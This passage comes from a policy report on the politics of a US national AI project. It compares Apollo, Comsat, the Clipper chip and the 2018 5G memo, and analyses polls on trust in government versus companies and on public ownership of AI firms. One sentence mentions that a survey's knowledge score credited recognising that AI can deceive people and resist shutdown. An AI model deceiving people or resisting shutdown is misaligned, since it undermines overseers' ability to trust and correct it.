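That acquiescence was fairly easy to get. Apollo took only tax money, and people who would rather have spent it on clean water or job training each lost too little to campaign about it. The gains were much more concentrated. At the peak, around 400,000 people worked on Apollo, mostly for contractors, and their senators and representatives voted on NASA's budget. Launius later put more weight on such supporters. He found that public support had mattered less than most people thought and that a small base of supporters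 had advanced NASA's work (abstract reproduced in Cowing, 2018, *NASA's Quest for Human Spaceflight Popular Appeal*).

NASA's budget began to fall three years before the first Moon landing, and in 1970 the agency cancelled the last three planned Apollo missions. Public doubts about the cost may have contributed, but so did the Vietnam War, and America had already won the race to the Moon.

### Who should own the satellites?

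Communications satellites raised the question of ownership more directly, because a private company already wanted to build them. AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network, designed a satellite called Telstar and paid NASA to launch it in July 1962. Within two weeks it was relaying live television between America and Europe.

Kennedy's officials had been working on a policy for a year by then. Edward Welsh, who ran the White House space council, told the COMSAT History Project that representatives of ten agencies reviewed a draft for five hours in July 1961 without any real argument. The arguments over government or private ownership began when they started writing a bill.

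Senator Robert Kerr of Oklahoma wanted the communications companies to own the satellite system. AT&T and RCA backed him, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Satellite Corporation*. Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee wanted public ownership, as Nicholas Katzenbach, then a senior Justice Department official, recalled in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Nicholas Katzenbach* (1985). The administration's proposal fell in between, with the telephone and telegraph companies and the public both owning stock in a new private company. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Communications satellite legislation* (1962) records seven days of hearings that April on the company and on a rival plan for a public satellite authority.

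Kefauver objected mainly to monopoly, according to Bernard Fensterwald, the staff director of the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, in the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Bernard Fensterwald* (1985). AT&T already owned much of the undersea cable network, so it might have held satellites back to protect its cables. Liberals also complained that private shareholders would profit from rockets taxpayers had paid for, a complaint they had also made about atomic reactors in 1954.

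Kefauver and nine other Democrats tried to block the bill with a filibuster. According to *Turning point*, a Senate history, the debate began in mid-June and continued on and off into August. One of the ten, Wayne Morse of Oregon, had set the record for the longest one-person filibuster in 1953. The liberals were badly outnumbered. The House had already passed a version of the bill by 354 to 9, and on 14 August the Senate voted 63 to 27 to end the debate. It was the first time since 1927 that the Senate had reached the two-thirds majority needed to do so.

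Kennedy signed the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962* on 31 August. The act provided that the United States would take part in a global satellite system through "a private corporation, subject to appropriate governmental regulation". Other communications companies would have equal access to the system, which partly answered the antitrust objection.

The new company, the Communications Satellite Corporation or Comsat, sold $200 million of stock in 1964. Telephone and telegraph companies bought half, and the public bought the other half. AT&T was the largest shareholder, with about 29%. The companies chose six of the fifteen directors, other shareholders chose six, and the president appointed three. In August 1964 the United States and ten other countries founded the consortium that became Intelsat, which owned the satellites. Most foreign members were state telephone agencies. Comsat managed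 the system and at first held 61% of the consortium, enough to outvote all the other members together. In 1971 the other countries negotiated a reduction in its power. Comsat remained the only American gateway to international satellites until President Reagan approved competitors in 1984.

The arrangement lasted because the companies that could have fought it hardest got a large share of it. Comsat is probably the closest American precedent for the AI joint venture that Aschenbrenner imagined, and Intelsat for Belfield's partnership of allied governments. But AT&T, like the companies that Congress kept out of atomic energy in 1946, gave up only a future opportunity. An AI developer would be giving up an existing business, and half the stock in a national project might not be enough to satisfy its investors.

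### The Clipper chip

By the early 1990s, people could encrypt a telephone call or an email well enough that the police could not understand it even with a warrant. On 16 April 1993 the Clinton administration announced a response, which the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary* (1993) called a "voluntary program". Manufacturers would put a chip called Clipper, designed by the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying agency, into telephones. The chip would encrypt calls strongly, but the government would keep a copy of every chip's key. Under this arrangement, called key escrow, two agencies would each hold half of each key, and investigators would need legal authorization, normally a court order, to obtain both halves.

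The government had ways to make the voluntary Clipper programme hard to refuse. Elmer-DeWitt (1994), in *Who Should Keep the Keys?*, wrote that the government would buy enough Clipper phones to bring the price down and restrict exports of competing products. If Clipper became the standard, anyone with a different system might have nobody to call. The FBI had concluded in 1993 that even these measures would fail unless the government also outlawed the alternatives, according to *Clipper (The Escrowed Encryption Standard)*, a university course page. That conclusion became public only in 1995, after a privacy group requested the documents, and it made people trust the administration even less.

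Opponents included Apple and about two dozen other companies and trade groups, civil liberties organizations, conservative columnists and the "cypherpunks", programmers who wanted everyone to have strong encryption. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility collected 45,000 signatures over the internet. The administration invited comments for months but went ahead anyway in February 1994, as it announced in the White House's *Statement of the Press Secretary* (1994).

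A few weeks later, Yankelovich Partners polled 1,000 Americans for *Time* and CNN. Two-thirds said that protecting the privacy of phone calls mattered more than preserving the police's ability to wiretap. When the pollsters told people about the Clipper chip, 80% opposed it. Elmer-DeWitt did not report how the pollsters described the chip, and most respondents had probably never thought about it, so a friendlier description might have produced a smaller majority. The wiretapping result is somewhat better evidence, because respondents did not have to learn about a new device during the call to answer that question.

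Historians disagree about why the plan failed. In May 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, discovered that users could forge the signal that identified which key investigators should request. This would let users keep the strong encryption while preventing the police from unlocking it. Kehl, Wilson and Bankston (2015), in *Doomed to Repeat History?*, called this discovery the final death blow. But Jarvis and Martin, in *A Milestone in Encryption Control*, pointed out that the government was still pursuing key escrow in 1997. The two accounts partly explain different things, since Blaze's discovery may have ended the chip without ending the policy.

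Jarvis and Martin interviewed eleven participants in the dispute, including former officials of the White House, the Commerce Department and the NSA. Most thought the technology industry's warning about foreign customers had been decisive. No German bank would want a product if the American government held the keys to it. The bank could easily buy another, since a trade group had counted 143 foreign encryption products in 1993 against 133 American ones. According to a record kept by Elon University, Senator Patrick Leahy made a similar point at a hearing in May 1994, asking what use Clipper would be across borders if foreign governments and networks would not adopt it.

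Microsoft led the lobbying, mostly through trade associations, and also gave money to civil liberties groups. Stewart Baker, the NSA's chief lawyer at the time, doubted privacy groups could have won by themselves, but thought they and Silicon Valley together were very hard to beat. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, said officials were more receptive to the business arguments than to the privacy ones.

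The administration tried to win the companies over with concessions. In July 1996 it proposed letting trusted private firms hold the keys instead of federal agencies. That October it offered to let companies export encryption with 56-bit keys, up from 40 bits, for two years if they promised to build products with key recovery, its new name for key escrow. This was valuable because each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes about 65,000 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one. More than fifty companies eventually joined an alliance to develop such products, but some probably just wanted the export licences. The European Commission rejected key escrow in October 1997, which left little hope of an international system. In 1999 the White House dropped nearly all restrictions on exporting ordinary commercial encryption.

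The interviews have obvious weaknesses. They took place in 2021, about 25 years after the events, and only a fifth of the people Jarvis and Martin approached agreed to talk. Lobbyists may also overestimate the effect of lobbying. One former NSA official disagreed with the majority and gave more credit to court rulings against the export controls and to public anger about privacy. Still, several officials who had worked on the policy named industry as the main reason for its defeat.

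### The 5G memo

In January 2018, almost a century after the Navy failed to win control of radio, a National Security Council official proposed that the government build the country's 5G network. Robert Spalding, an Air Force brigadier general and former defence attaché in Beijing, had been circulating slides and a memo among federal agencies. Axios' *Scoop* (2018) revealed them on 28 January.

Spalding's preferred plan in *Secure 5G* (2018) was a single national network, finished within three years, on which AT&T, Verizon and other carriers would rent capacity. A single network would be faster because it could use all 500 megahertz of the best available band of radio spectrum, delivering several gigabits per second to a phone. If carriers split the band into 100-megahertz blocks, each network would deliver only several hundred megabits per second. The government could also invoke national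 security to override local rules on antenna placement. Carriers could still build their own networks at higher frequencies, so the monopoly would cover only part of the airwaves. Spalding also described an alternative in which competing carriers would build and own everything, and conceded that it would disrupt the industry less.

Spalding's main argument was about China. The Chinese company Huawei had supplied about 11% of the world's mobile radio equipment in 2011 and had since caught up with its largest Western competitors, Ericsson and Nokia. The Chinese government reserved up to 70% of its home market for Huawei and another Chinese firm, ZTE, and had given Huawei an estimated $100 billion line of credit for deals abroad. Spalding feared that whoever led in 5G would also lead in the technologies that depended on it. He compared China's work on AI to the Manhattan Project and warned that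 without a secure national network America would be at a permanent disadvantage.

Spalding expected strong support from T-Mobile, mixed feelings at AT&T, Verizon and Sprint, and clear opposition only from satellite companies. This was far too optimistic. The carriers had already invested heavily in the technology, and their trade association, CTIA, agreed that winning the 5G race was a national priority but wanted the government to leave it to the market.

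All five members of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), three Republicans and two Democrats, opposed the plan within two days, according to Axios' *Federal 5G proposal hits major resistance* (2018). The Republican chairman, Ajit Pai, called it a "costly and counterproductive distraction". Another Republican, Michael O'Rielly, compared it to a lead balloon made out of a Ford Pinto, a car notorious for catching fire, as TV Tech's *Axios* reported. The Democrat Mignon Clyburn was more polite but also doubted that a federal network was the best way to win on 5G (*Commissioner Clyburn Statement on 5G Deployment*, 2018). In Congress, Greg Walden, the Republican who chaired the House committee on telecommunications, said "We're not Venezuela" (Meyer, *Here's What You Need To Know About That 'Nationalized 5G' Proposal*, 2018).

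Within a day of the leak, White House officials told reporters that the document was out of date and that the network would probably never happen. Publicly, the press secretary said only that discussions were at a very early stage. Spalding's last day at the White House was 31 January, three days after the story appeared. His superiors had told him before the story ran that he was leaving (Axios, 2018), so the leak was not why he lost the job. But they thought his advocacy had gone beyond his role, according to the Benton Institute's *National Security Council official behind 5G memo leaves White House*.

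The idea came up again in September 2020, when the Pentagon asked companies whether it should own and run 5G networks. Republican senators objected, and nothing came of it. By early 2021 carriers and other bidders had offered about $81 billion at auction for 280 of the 500 megahertz that Spalding had wanted for the government. That sum gives some idea of how much the carriers stood to lose.

### Was rivalry with China enough?

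Few of the critics denied that China was a problem. Jessica Rosenworcel, the other Democrat on the FCC, said the memo had correctly identified the problem but proposed the wrong solution. The administration soon chose a cheaper solution. In May 2019 President Trump signed an order that let the commerce secretary review purchases of foreign communications technology that might endanger national security, and the White House's *Raising the Bar to Protect Federal Government and Private-Sector Data* ruled out "network nationalization" as a way to protect American networks. Cheng and Katzke expected Washington to handle AI in the same way.

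For some critics, the comparison with China counted against the plan. Hennessey, in *Twenty questions for the Trump Team on nationalizing 5G wireless*, complained that its author was using China as a model for American policy. Tom Wheeler, a Democrat who had chaired the FCC until 2017, argued in *Building a secure 5G network without nationalization* that even European governments had learned from experience that owning telephone networks was a bad idea. People who want a national AI project to beat China should expect both objections.

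Still, the 5G memo was rather weak. No president had endorsed it, no crisis made it urgent, and parts of it were unrealistic. Analysts told Meyer that national coverage would take more than a decade and that the rural customers meant to provide the early revenue were too few to pay for much. The memo's quick failure is good evidence that rivalry with China was not enough to get an unfinished plan past united opposition from the industry and its regulators. A president who made the same argument about AI after an alarming Chinese breakthrough would start from a much stronger position, more like Kennedy's in 1961.

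### Popularity, privacy and profits

| | Apollo | Comsat | Clipper | 5G memo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible benefit | Moon landings on television | Overseas calls and live broadcasts | Secure calls, which few people were asking for | Faster mobile internet, which carriers already promised |
| Threat to privacy | None | Little | Government held the keys | No anonymity on the network |
| Money for industry | Contracts for thousands of firms | Half the stock for carriers | Some chip sales, but lost customers abroad | Orders for equipment makers, rent for carriers to pay |
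| Organized losers | None of any size | Supporters of public ownership | Software companies and privacy groups | Carriers |
| Result | Completed, then cut back | Lasted for decades | Failed | Never began |

The position of organized business fits the results in all four cases, while popularity does not explain them very well. Most people opposed both the Clipper chip and paying for a trip to the Moon, yet the chip failed and Apollo went ahead. Companies made money from Apollo and Comsat but expected to lose money from the Clipper chip and the 5G plan, and those concentrated losses produced a fight, as Wilson's theory predicts.

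The role of privacy is harder to assess because both failed plans threatened it. Spalding wanted a network that could identify attackers, which meant ending anonymity, and a security expert told Meyer that a government network would make surveillance much easier. But the regulators and politicians who rejected Spalding's plan talked mainly about markets and investment. This and the interviews about Clipper suggest that privacy worries help build a coalition, but companies contribute more to its success.

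Public support for a government project probably depends less on visible benefits than on whether people think they need the government to get them. No private company was going to the Moon in 1969, but mobile customers could expect 5G from their existing carriers. A national AI project would have the same difficulty as a government 5G network, because the public already gets new models from private companies every few months.

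Such a project would divide the industry. Chipmakers, builders and power companies could profit from it as aerospace firms did from Apollo, while frontier developers would be in the same position as the carriers unless the government offered them something like the Comsat stock. Many people tell chatbots things they would never say on the telephone, so a state project that offered the public a chatbot would worry privacy groups at least as much as Clipper did. American AI companies also sell abroad, and foreign customers might well refuse a model that the US government controlled. In the 1990s, the prospect of losing foreign sales persuaded officials after a poll showing 80% opposition had failed to.

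## Polls on whom the public trusts to run advanced AI

No published poll appears to have asked whether people want a single government AI project with rival developers barred. Pollsters usually ask whether the government should regulate AI, or whether people trust it to do so well, and the answers are only indirect evidence of how people view consolidation.

### Who should "manage and operate" the most capable systems?

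The research organization RAND came closest to asking about consolidation, in a survey of 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025. Respondents had to pick the one party they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, 2026). The options, shown in random order, were the US government, a foreign government, private firms, a public-private partnership, a multinational partnership, "no oversight necessary" and "none of the above".

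"None of the above" was the most common answer. The two kinds of partnership came next, and more than half of the people who chose an arrangement chose one of them. The US government and private firms had moderate support. Since three answers were more popular than the US government, at most a quarter of respondents chose it.

This result suggests weak initial support for a national project, but it probably understates how many people would accept one. RAND asked only for a first choice, and someone who would most like a multinational partnership might still prefer the US government to Google. Some public-private partnerships would also consolidate development, such as Aschenbrenner's merged company working with the Pentagon. Others, such as a joint testing programme, would leave every developer independent. Respondents who chose a public-private partnership could therefore have had very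 different arrangements in mind.

Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as roughly equivalent to having no opinion. This is partly fair, because the list had no "not sure" option. But people who distrust every institution would also have chosen "none of the above", as would people who wanted scientists or a non-profit in charge, since the list included neither. Both groups could be large. In Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, one in five said they trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. A government trying to consolidate AI development could hope to persuade undecided people but would have a much harder time persuading those who trust no one.

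"Multinational partnership" is also a slightly unfortunate phrase. RAND meant a partnership between countries, but some respondents may have thought of multinational companies.

The popularity of multinational partnerships surprised the researchers because the same people cared a lot about American leadership. On a scale from 0 to 10, 72% rated the importance of US leadership in AI at 6 or higher, according to RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025). These views are compatible if people imagine America leading the partnership. But Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,036 people by Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance, in which support for international cooperation fell from 47% to 34% when it would require the United States to cede control. RAND's question didn't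 mention ceding control, so its result may exaggerate how many people would put AI under an international body.

How strongly Americans want their country to lead in AI also varies with the wording of the question. In June 2026, 43% of Americans called US leadership extremely or very important and another 34% called it somewhat important, according to Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026). The share who called it extremely or very important was 54% among Republicans and 34% among Democrats. It was 56% among people aged 65 or over and 26% among those under 30, so younger voters may find the race with China a weak argument for a national project.

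### What goes with choosing the government

Sargent and colleagues also looked for attitudes that went with each choice, using a multinomial logit regression, a method for outcomes that fall into several unordered categories. Their baseline category was "none of the above". Each coefficient describes how the odds of choosing an arrangement rather than "none of the above" differ between people who are one point apart on a rating but alike on everything else in the model. The odds are the probability of choosing the arrangement divided by the probability of choosing "none of the above".

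The coefficients are logarithms, so the table shows the main ones as percentage changes in the odds. "n.s." marks changes that were not statistically significant.

| One point higher on | US government | Private firms | Public-private partnership | Multinational partnership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern about Chinese leadership in AI | +14% | +11% | +4% (n.s.) | −4% (n.s.) |
| Importance of monitoring advanced AI | +12% | −9% | +2% (n.s.) | +23% |
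| Importance of US leadership in AI | +26% | +19% | +28% | +18% |

Because these changes multiply across the scale, someone with the greatest possible concern about China has almost four times the odds of choosing the US government over "none of the above" as someone with no concern. The odds are about eight times as high for monitoring and multinational partnerships.

People who were more concerned about China were more likely to choose an American operator, but their concern barely predicted whether they chose the government or private firms. If the concern causes the choice, a campaign that raised fears about China might increase support for leaving AI with American companies almost as much as support for government control. That would fit what happened to the 5G memo, whose critics mostly agreed with its view of China but still preferred to leave the network to the carriers.

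These coefficients compare each arrangement with "none of the above", so an arrangement with a positive coefficient can still lose supporters to one with a larger coefficient. In a hypothetical group of 100 people who rate monitoring at 5, suppose 30 choose "none of the above", 24 a multinational partnership, 20 a public-private partnership, 14 private firms and 12 the US government. The model implies that among 100 otherwise similar people who rate it at 10, 20 would choose "none of the above", 45 a multinational partnership, 15 a public-private partnership, 6 private firms and 14 the US government. The government gains only two people, and public-private partnerships lose five even though their coefficient is positive.

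The significance tests have the same limitation, because they compare each arrangement with "none of the above" and not with the other arrangements. Finding a significant coefficient for the government and an insignificant one for public-private partnerships therefore does not show that the two differ.

The regression also cannot establish causes. Something else, most obviously political party, might make people both worry about China and choose the US government. The model leaves out party and includes only sex, generation, household income and the three ratings. Republicans care more about American leadership than Democrats do, and a Republican was president when RAND ran the survey. An analysis that included party might find a smaller link between worrying about China and choosing the government, or possibly none.

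The share choosing the US government as operator did not vary significantly by sex, generation or income. Men chose private firms and both kinds of partnership more often than women did, and people with household incomes above $50,000 chose the partnerships more often than those with the lowest incomes.

### Government or companies?

Whether Americans trust the government or AI companies more depends heavily on the question asked. The table compares results from a Fox News poll reported by Balara (2025) in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans by the AI developer Anthropic (2026), Fathom's *AI Governance*, and Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), which polled 1,690 adults.

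| Poll | Subject of the question | Government | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balara, December 2025 | Who should oversee AI | States 26%, Congress 24%, president 11% | 28% |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | Trust to make decisions about AI | Federal government 20% | 15% |
| Fathom, early 2026 | Trust to govern AI | Federal agencies 51%, elected officials 37% | 61% |
| Verasight, June 2026 | Final say in safety disputes | 49% | 15% |

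The tech industry came first in the Fox News poll partly because the list split the government into the states, Congress and the president, which together had 61%. The 11% for the president is the most worrying figure for supporters of consolidation, since a national project would probably sit in the executive branch. More people might accept a project that answered to Congress, as the Atomic Energy Commission partly did.

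Fathom's survey found more trust in companies than in government, and Anthropic's found the reverse. Fathom asked about "tech companies", which may have made people think of products they like, while Anthropic asked about AI companies. Anthropic has an obvious interest in the subject, but its result is unlikely to be self-serving because AI companies came last. Independent experts came first in both surveys, with 71% in Fathom's and 43% in Anthropic's.

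The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, also found a preference for experts when it surveyed people on who should decide whether and how to develop such systems. In *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), international scientific organizations came first, national government agencies a very close second, and the companies fourth. A board of scientists with real power over a national project, like the one Hastings-Woodhouse proposed, might therefore make the project more acceptable.

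Bryson Gillette grouped the same respondents by how much they knew about what AI can already do. The least knowledgeable most often wanted the technology companies to decide, while the most knowledgeable preferred international and then independent scientific organizations. Government agencies were among the top two choices only in the middle group and, for superhuman AI, in the bottom group. But respondents earned points for recognizing that AI can deceive people and resist being shut down, so the knowledge score may partly measure worry about AI. The results therefore don't establish that learning about AI makes people want scientists in charge.

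Verasight's question about disputes produced the largest lead for the government. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) reported almost no party difference, with 53% of Democrats and 52% of Republicans giving the government the final say. Verasight also asked about an actual dispute between the Trump administration and Anthropic over the safety of a new model. Thirty percent of respondents trusted the government more to judge whether the model was safe, 14% trusted Anthropic more, and 56% said they did not know enough to have an opinion, compared with 35% who were unsure about disputes in general.

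A February 2026 poll appears to contradict this. In ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 67% said companies have a responsibility to limit how customers use their products, even if the government disagrees. The two results may be consistent if people usually side with whoever wants the stricter limit. In a safety dispute, they probably imagine the government restraining a company, while the February question describes a company restraining its customers. A national project would remove restraints set by companies, because no independent company could refuse a government request.

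Fear of large technology companies has also grown relative to fear of government. In Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*, a poll from June 2026, 52% of registered voters called Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future and 47% chose big government. In 2019, 58% chose big government and 35% chose technology companies. Donald Trump was president both times, so a change of party in the White House cannot explain the shift. But the question covers the whole technology industry, and voters who fear Amazon and Facebook may not have considered who should train AI models. Very conservative voters still saw big government as the greater threat by 11 points.

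### Trust follows the presidency, up to a point

If Siegrist's findings on trust apply to AI, people's confidence in the government should depend partly on who is running it. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) allows a rough test, because Pew asked the same questions under President Biden in 2024 and under President Trump in February 2026. The table shows the share of people in or leaning towards each party who had little or no confidence.

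| Little or no confidence in | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The US government to regulate AI effectively | 54% | 74% | 70% | 61% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 65% | 60% | 53% |

Republicans became more confident in the government than Democrats, a reversal the theory predicts. The question about companies helps distinguish a change in trust in the government from a broader change in attitudes toward AI. Democrats lost far more confidence in the government than in companies. Republicans gained similar amounts of confidence in both, so their shift may reflect feeling better about AI as much as trusting Trump's administration.

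Even so, 61% of Republicans had little or no confidence in a government their own party controlled. Among all adults, that share rose from 62% to 67%. A president who proposed a national project would start with most of the other party, and probably much of his own, doubting the government's competence. In a May 2026 CBS News survey, two-thirds of Americans thought government policy probably or certainly would not ensure that people use AI appropriately, with Republicans generally divided (CBS News, *most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, 2026).

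People who doubt the government's ability to regulate AI often still want it to do more. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports results from two waves of a national panel. In February and March, 65% of respondents said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats. At about the same time, 74% of Democrats told Pew they had little confidence in the government's ability to regulate it. If both samples are representative, at least half of Democrats must have held both views.

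People can doubt the government's competence and still want it to regulate AI, just as someone can think the police are bad at solving burglaries and still want more police. But those views are a poor basis for consolidation, which would require much more competence from the government than regulation does. Skilled companies can still build the models under a mediocre regulator, but nobody else would be building them if a national project turned out to be mediocre.

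### Regulating AI, blocking it and building it

Polls on AI often don't distinguish between three government powers that voters might judge quite differently: making rules for companies, stopping a company from releasing a model, and building models.

Support for regulating AI is broad and fairly stable. In June and July 2026, 68% of Annenberg's panel said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and only 8% said it had done too much. The slight rise since the winter was within the margin of error. Democrats felt more strongly, but 58% of Republicans agreed. In the spring wave, 52% wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15% preferred the states, and a third were unsure.

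That support also seems to survive counterarguments. When the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) presented the argument that regulation might harm innovation, many people found it persuasive, but majorities of both parties still backed five proposals for federal rules. In AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), 62% of likely voters preferred government-led safety standards and 24% company-led ones. The institute advocates regulation and used an opt-in online panel, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but they are consistent with the other polls.

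The power to block a release goes further than the power to require testing. Verasight found 81% in favour of letting the federal government block an AI system that the government found to pose a risk, and 19% against. A smaller share, 49%, gave the government the final say in safety disputes, but most of the gap probably comes from the answer options. The question about blocking did not offer "not sure", and excluding unsure respondents from the question about disputes raises the government's share to 77%. The blocking question also assumed that the system posed a risk, which is usually the point in dispute.

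There is much less evidence on whether people want the government to build AI. When Fathom asked people to choose between public AI infrastructure and private companies, 50% chose public infrastructure and 37% chose private companies. But "infrastructure" could mean computers for universities, and a country can have public infrastructure alongside private developers. Only 36% called it very important for the government to build public AI infrastructure, compared with 90% for child safety. That put public infrastructure near the bottom of a list of twenty principles.

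In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe, then at Oxford's Center for the Governance of AI, asked Americans whom they trusted to build AI and whom they trusted to manage it. Campus Technology's *Who Do We Trust to Develop and Manage AI?* (2019) reported that 50% trusted university researchers to build AI and 49% trusted the US military. GovAI (2019) reported that people trusted technology companies and non-governmental organizations more than the government to manage it. The military's high score suggests that a Pentagon project might begin with more public confidence than one run by a new civilian agency. That would reverse the politics of 1946, when civilian control was the popular cause. But the survey predates ChatGPT by four years, so few respondents can have had today's systems in mind.

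Anthropic's survey found that 71% of Americans thought the government should be involved in the "development and regulation" of AI. A supporter of a national project could cite this as a large majority for government development, while an opponent could reply that most people were surely thinking of regulation. Because the question combined the two, the result can't settle the disagreement.

To make a poll on consolidation useful, pollsters would have to tell respondents what would happen to the private companies, much as the 1947 questions on atomic energy included what America would give up. A split-sample experiment could vary whether the Pentagon or a civilian agency runs the project, whether people can still use ChatGPT, and whether other companies must stop frontier work.

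Support for a national project would also depend on the alternative. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about banning local data centres, 57% chose the ban over data centres with no AI-specific rules, but only 38% chose it over data centres with safety requirements and other guardrails. A national project might similarly appeal much more when compared with unregulated companies than with regulated ones. The voters polled also preferred mandatory standards to a temporary ban on more powerful systems, by 66% to 21%.

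### Experts and other countries

Few surveys of AI researchers cover who should run the most advanced systems. The closest is *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), for which Zhang, Dafoe and colleagues surveyed 524 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The researchers had high trust in international and scientific organizations to shape AI in the public interest, moderate trust in most Western technology companies, and low trust in national militaries. The public, by contrast, had trusted the military about as much as universities. A Pentagon project might therefore be popular with voters but put off the researchers it needed to hire. However, the researchers were surveyed in 2019, and the field has grown enormously since then.

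Other experts have forecast what governments will do. In *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, participants in a three-hour forecasting workshop gave a central estimate of 34% that a project led by the US government would be first to develop the advanced AI they were considering, with a wide 90% interval of 11% to 61%. They gave a 46% chance that, if such a project came first, the military or an intelligence agency would control it. In a 2026 survey of 350 experts by the think tank CFR, 75% expected companies and other non-state actors to gain leverage over governments. Someone who shares that expectation might see a national project as more necessary but less likely to overcome the companies' resistance.

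Polls in other countries deal mostly with regulation. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) found that, across 25 countries, more people trusted their own government and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua, summarizing Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), gives medians of 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. An American national project would probably have trouble winning foreign customers' trust, as the Clipper chip did. Belfield's partnership with allied governments might do better, particularly if Europeans had a real say in it.

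According to the same summary, 31% of Americans trusted their own government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest figure of any country surveyed and well below the average of 54%. Public resistance to a government project might therefore be weaker in many other countries, but hardly any of them besides China have a frontier developer to consolidate.

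## Polls and experiments on public ownership of AI companies

Two polls in the summer of 2026 found very different levels of support for public ownership, with higher support for the much more drastic proposal. In June, Verasight found that 69% of adults supported a proposal to make AI companies transfer half of their stock to a public fund. In July, a CNBC poll found that only 19% of voters thought it appropriate for the federal government to own a portion of US-based companies, while 49% thought it was not appropriate and 32% were undecided (Opinion Today, 2026).

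### Why the answers were so far apart

Public opinion probably did not change much in the three weeks between the polls, but CNBC interviewed 1,000 registered voters, while Verasight surveyed adults in general. Registered voters tend to be older, and older people liked the stock transfer less, but 62% of Verasight's respondents aged 65 or over still supported it.

The answer options explain part of the gap. CNBC's poll let voters say they were undecided, whereas Verasight offered only four answers, from "strongly support" to "strongly oppose". On three other questions in the same survey, Verasight let people say they were unsure or didn't know enough, and between 33% and 56% did so. Many of the people who backed the stock transfer had probably never thought about it. Polls often record such opinions. For *Pseudo-Opinions on Public Affairs* (1980), George Bishop and colleagues asked people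 in the Cincinnati area about a "Public Affairs Act" that did not exist, and about a third gave an opinion.

A rough calculation suggests that the lack of a "not sure" option in Verasight's poll explains less than half of the 50-point gap between the two polls. If CNBC's undecided voters had leaned the same way as everyone else, 28% would have called federal ownership appropriate. If instead a third of Verasight's respondents had chosen "not sure", drawn proportionally from both sides, 46% would have supported the transfer and 21% would have opposed it.

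The questions also concerned different companies. "US-based companies" could mean a supermarket chain or a local manufacturer. AI companies are fairly unpopular. In Verasight's survey, 37% said they do more harm than good, and 27% said the opposite. Even banks did better, with 20% saying they do more harm and 38% saying they do more good. Common Dreams' *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants* describes a Cook Political Report poll of 37 swing districts, in which voters viewed AI companies unfavourably by two to one. People who dislike an industry will presumably worry less about its shareholders.

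The polls also proposed different owners. Verasight described a fund "owned by the American public", which may have made respondents think of dividends they would receive. CNBC's question named the federal government, which may have made them think of officials instead, and most Americans have little confidence in the government's ability even to regulate AI. In practice the difference might be small, because Congress would create the fund and decide who ran it.

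The voters CNBC polled may also have been thinking of President Trump. By July 2026, his administration had negotiated 30 deals for stakes in companies, worth almost $27 billion, according to Wilkins. Verasight's 69% comes from the half of its respondents who were told that the AI proposal came from "a Senator". The other half were told that it came from Senator Bernie Sanders.

Finally, people can support a measure without thinking it appropriate as a general rule. Someone might oppose state ownership of companies but make an exception for AI, just as many people who dislike government borrowing accept it in a war. The two questions differed in so many ways that the polls cannot show how much each difference mattered.

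### The same contradiction over Intel

Polls had conflicted in a similar way a year earlier, when the Trump administration took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. The Washington Times (2025) reported a survey by Plymouth Union Public (PUP) Research in which 62% said the government "should have a stake" in companies that are part of national security and receive taxpayer support. Napolitan News Service's *Just 23% Say It Is Appropriate for Government To Take Significant Ownership* (2025) reported a survey taken a few days after PUP's, in which 23% favoured a significant federal stake in a private company and 56% opposed it.

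PUP's question included two reasons to say yes: the companies mattered to national security, and taxpayers were already paying to support them. PUP also seems not to have offered an undecided option, since independents' answers (52% to 48%) add up to 100%. It surveyed only 600 people, so the margin of error would be at least 4 points. Napolitan's general question included neither reason, and the word "significant" may have put some people off.

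When Napolitan asked about the Intel purchase itself, 43% favoured it and 38% opposed it. So at least a fifth of voters must have favoured this stake without calling such stakes appropriate in general. Cygnal, a polling firm that works mainly for Republicans, found the same pattern the following week. In its *Survey of Likely 2026 General Election Voters* (2025), 27% supported federal stakes in companies that receive government funding and 58% opposed them, but 48% supported the Intel stake and 36% opposed it.

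The table puts these results beside those from 2026. The last column leaves out undecided people to make the polls easier to compare.

| Poll | What the government or public would own | In favour | Undecided | In favour, undecided left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNBC, July 2026 | A portion of US-based companies | 19% | 32% | 28% |
| Napolitan News Service, August 2025 | A significant stake in a private company | 23% | 21% | 29% |
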